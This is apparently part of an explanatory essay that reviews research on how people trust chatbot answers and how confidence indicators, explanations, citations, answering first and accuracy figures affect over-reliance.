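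In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, and 59% said so about everyday matters such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways they reported checking an answer, while looking for more information online was one of the most common. Only 39 people said they never checked answers, though experiments that record what people do suggest that people check much less than they report.

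### Snake plants, physics and blood pressure

In June 2025 Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block pushed across a frictionless surface, or the dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol. Some people saw a correct answer. Others saw a wrong one, in which the chatbot advised watering the plant every day, gave the acceleration as 8 metres per second squared instead of 2, or recommended starting labetalol at 500 mg instead of 100 mg twice a day.

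The screenshot had either no indicator or one of these:

- a label saying "high confidence" or "low confidence"
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a figure of 85% or 30%
- icons showing that the answer had sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so the level shown was unrelated to whether the answer was right. People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the indicator affected belief about as much as whether the answer was right did.

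High confidence raised ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so this kind of indicator, like a hedge, helps only if the system puts low confidence mainly on its wrong answers. If it did so perfectly, and the two effects simply added together, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers would grow from 0.15 to about 0.3 points, which is still small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, about 0.9. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), by contrast, showing the AI's confidence helped people follow right suggestions and resist wrong ones. People in the larger experiment had less reason to pay attention because they only looked at a screenshot and made no decisions.

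Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust and labels the highest. The difference was only about 0.13 standard deviations, and it doesn't show that labels are better, since it is an improvement for people to trust a wrong answer less.

People thought the medical answers were less accurate than the others. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators also had less effect on medical questions, but in their analysis of perceived accuracy, the effect of high or low confidence did not differ reliably between topics.

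### Once people know the answer

On the next screen, participants learned whether the chatbot had been right, and rated their trust in it again. The type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. Trust was now nearly two standard deviations higher if the chatbot had been right than if it had been wrong. We should expect this, because an indicator is only a clue to whether an answer is right, and people who already know don't need it. Indicators could still do harm in ordinary use. Nobody tells the homeowner whether the answer about her wall is right, so the indicator still affects how much she trusts the chatbot.

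Warren and colleagues also conclude that a confident wrong answer damages trust more than a right answer shown with low confidence. One interviewee, imagining a confident error, said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." In the experiment, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence answer and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. But high confidence had generally produced more favourable ratings to begin with, so trust had further to fall. Comparing confident errors with doubtful right answers also fails to separate the effect of the confidence indicator from the much larger effect of the answer being wrong.

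### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of explanations and source links separately for right and wrong AI answers. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither, and the researchers asked participants not to search elsewhere. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

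| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only an answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Most chatbots already explain their answers, though, and adding sources to an explanation had a smaller effect, raising agreement with right answers by 2 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 6.

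Sources without an explanation protected people best against wrong answers, but whether a chatbot should drop its explanations depends on how often it is right. At the rates in the table, people would answer more questions correctly with sources alone than with sources and an explanation only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would get about 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate chatbot the same way.

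Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers found these contradictions in the AI's text rather than planting them, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so it is unclear whether one would also make people less likely to agree with a right answer.

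Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. That might help because people can see that 213 million and 430 million conflict without knowing the subject. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. The homeowner, for example, can't easily check an explanation of why her wall is sound.

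### Citations that nobody opens

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Part of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to open sources.

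An irrelevant citation can make an answer more persuasive if people trust it without opening it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT whatever they liked and got answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random ones taken from other people's questions. Answers with random citations were trusted more than answers with none, but less than answers with relevant ones. Five citations did not raise trust detectably more than one. Participants checked a citation for only 9.77% of the answers that had any, and they trusted those answers less than the ones they didn't check. They may have disliked what they found, or checked because they already had doubts.

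In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) gave 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search about subjects such as gun control and inflation. Broken or invented references raised trust about as much as valid ones. Highlighting text to show the AI's confidence lowered trust, even when green marked some passages as highly certain. Warren and colleagues report that in the 2025 experiment with disclaimers, highlighting uncertain text also made people more likely to reject correct answers.

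A hedge might prompt people to open the sources. In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, "I'm not sure" raised the rate of checking from 30% to 70%, but only six people took part.

### Checking in real conversations

In the exchanges that Biswas and Lin studied, chatbots referred to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of their answers but gave a web address in only 1.33%. A user who reads that "structural engineers agree" usually has no link to follow. Both figures are uncertain. The word search used to find appeals to authority often flagged answers that made none, and correcting for this would lower the first figure to about 21%. The saved records had also lost some links that users may have seen, so the second figure may be too low.

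Users asked for support or disputed answers far more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. Users were also slightly more likely to ask for support after an answer that expressed uncertainty. The records do not show which answers were wrong or which links people opened, so they can't show whether the answers people questioned were correct.

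People in these records check an answer by asking the same chatbot a question such as "Are you sure?" A small preliminary study by Kim and colleagues suggests that this may reassure people without correcting them. Sixteen people answered three questions with ChatGPT's help, then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling the chatbot it was wrong. They gave the same answer on 44 of 47 second attempts. Their confidence rose on 19 attempts and fell on 8. Opening sources looked more useful. In 11 cases, someone answered correctly even though ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of those the person had checked a source.

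### Answering before the AI does

Someone who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which making people commit to a judgement first, or withholding information from them, reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three methods of this kind did not reduce bias among 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

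In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters when doctors consult an AI, using 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4. Doctors who diagnosed a case before consulting the AI scored 82% on average, up from 75% for their first answers. Those who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, but chance could explain the difference. The group that started with the AI did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. However, the AI scored at least 87% by itself, so following it was usually wise. The trial did not separately measure how doctors responded to the AI's mistakes, which is where answering first should help most.

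Answering first took about a minute longer per case, though the difference could be due to chance. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers in with the case, and the AI seemed to lean towards those answers despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. A designer could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI had given its own.

People may also stick to their first answer when the AI has a better one. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* reports that clinicians tended to keep their initial diagnoses after consulting a medical AI, and suggests that asking for those diagnoses first may have made this worse. Many experiments on reliance also ask people for their own answer first, so they may understate how readily people follow a chatbot in ordinary use.

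### Telling people how often the AI is right

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of the questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI performed as well as its record, they would have done much better by copying it every time. Seeing explanations afterwards made them more confident but no more accurate. The published statistics imply that only about 27 people took part. Everyone knew the 76% figure, so the experiment can't show how knowing it affected them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier research in which information about accuracy could increase reliance.

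A single accuracy figure for a chatbot can help people decide when to defer to it, because they can compare the figure with how sure they are of their own answer. But they can't use it to tell which answers are wrong, because it is the same for every answer. Separate figures for each subject would help more, especially when someone trusts a chatbot about walls because it gave good advice about a boiler.

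The table compares the main remedies.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | General caution | Less over-reliance in some settings, but generally no better judgement | Very low | Same warning on every answer |
| Confidence display | Belief in one answer | Small effect, similar for right and wrong answers | Needs a good estimate of confidence | People interpret it differently |
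| Explanation | Agreement with the AI | More agreement with right and wrong answers | Reading time | Makes errors persuasive |
| Sources | Ability to check | More agreement with right answers, less with wrong ones | Time to open and read them | People trust them unread |
| Answering first | Order of judgement and advice | Mixed | Extra time on each decision | People may cling to their own errors |
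| Overall accuracy figure | General level of trust | Can increase reliance, but people may still follow a good AI too little | Needs testing on similar questions | Doesn't identify wrong answers |

Most of these remedies assume an answer is either right or wrong, so they are less useful to the brother who asked whether he was right to leave the party. Sources could still help him check the facts behind the chatbot's verdict. He could also write down his sister's side of the story before asking, so he would notice if the chatbot left it out.
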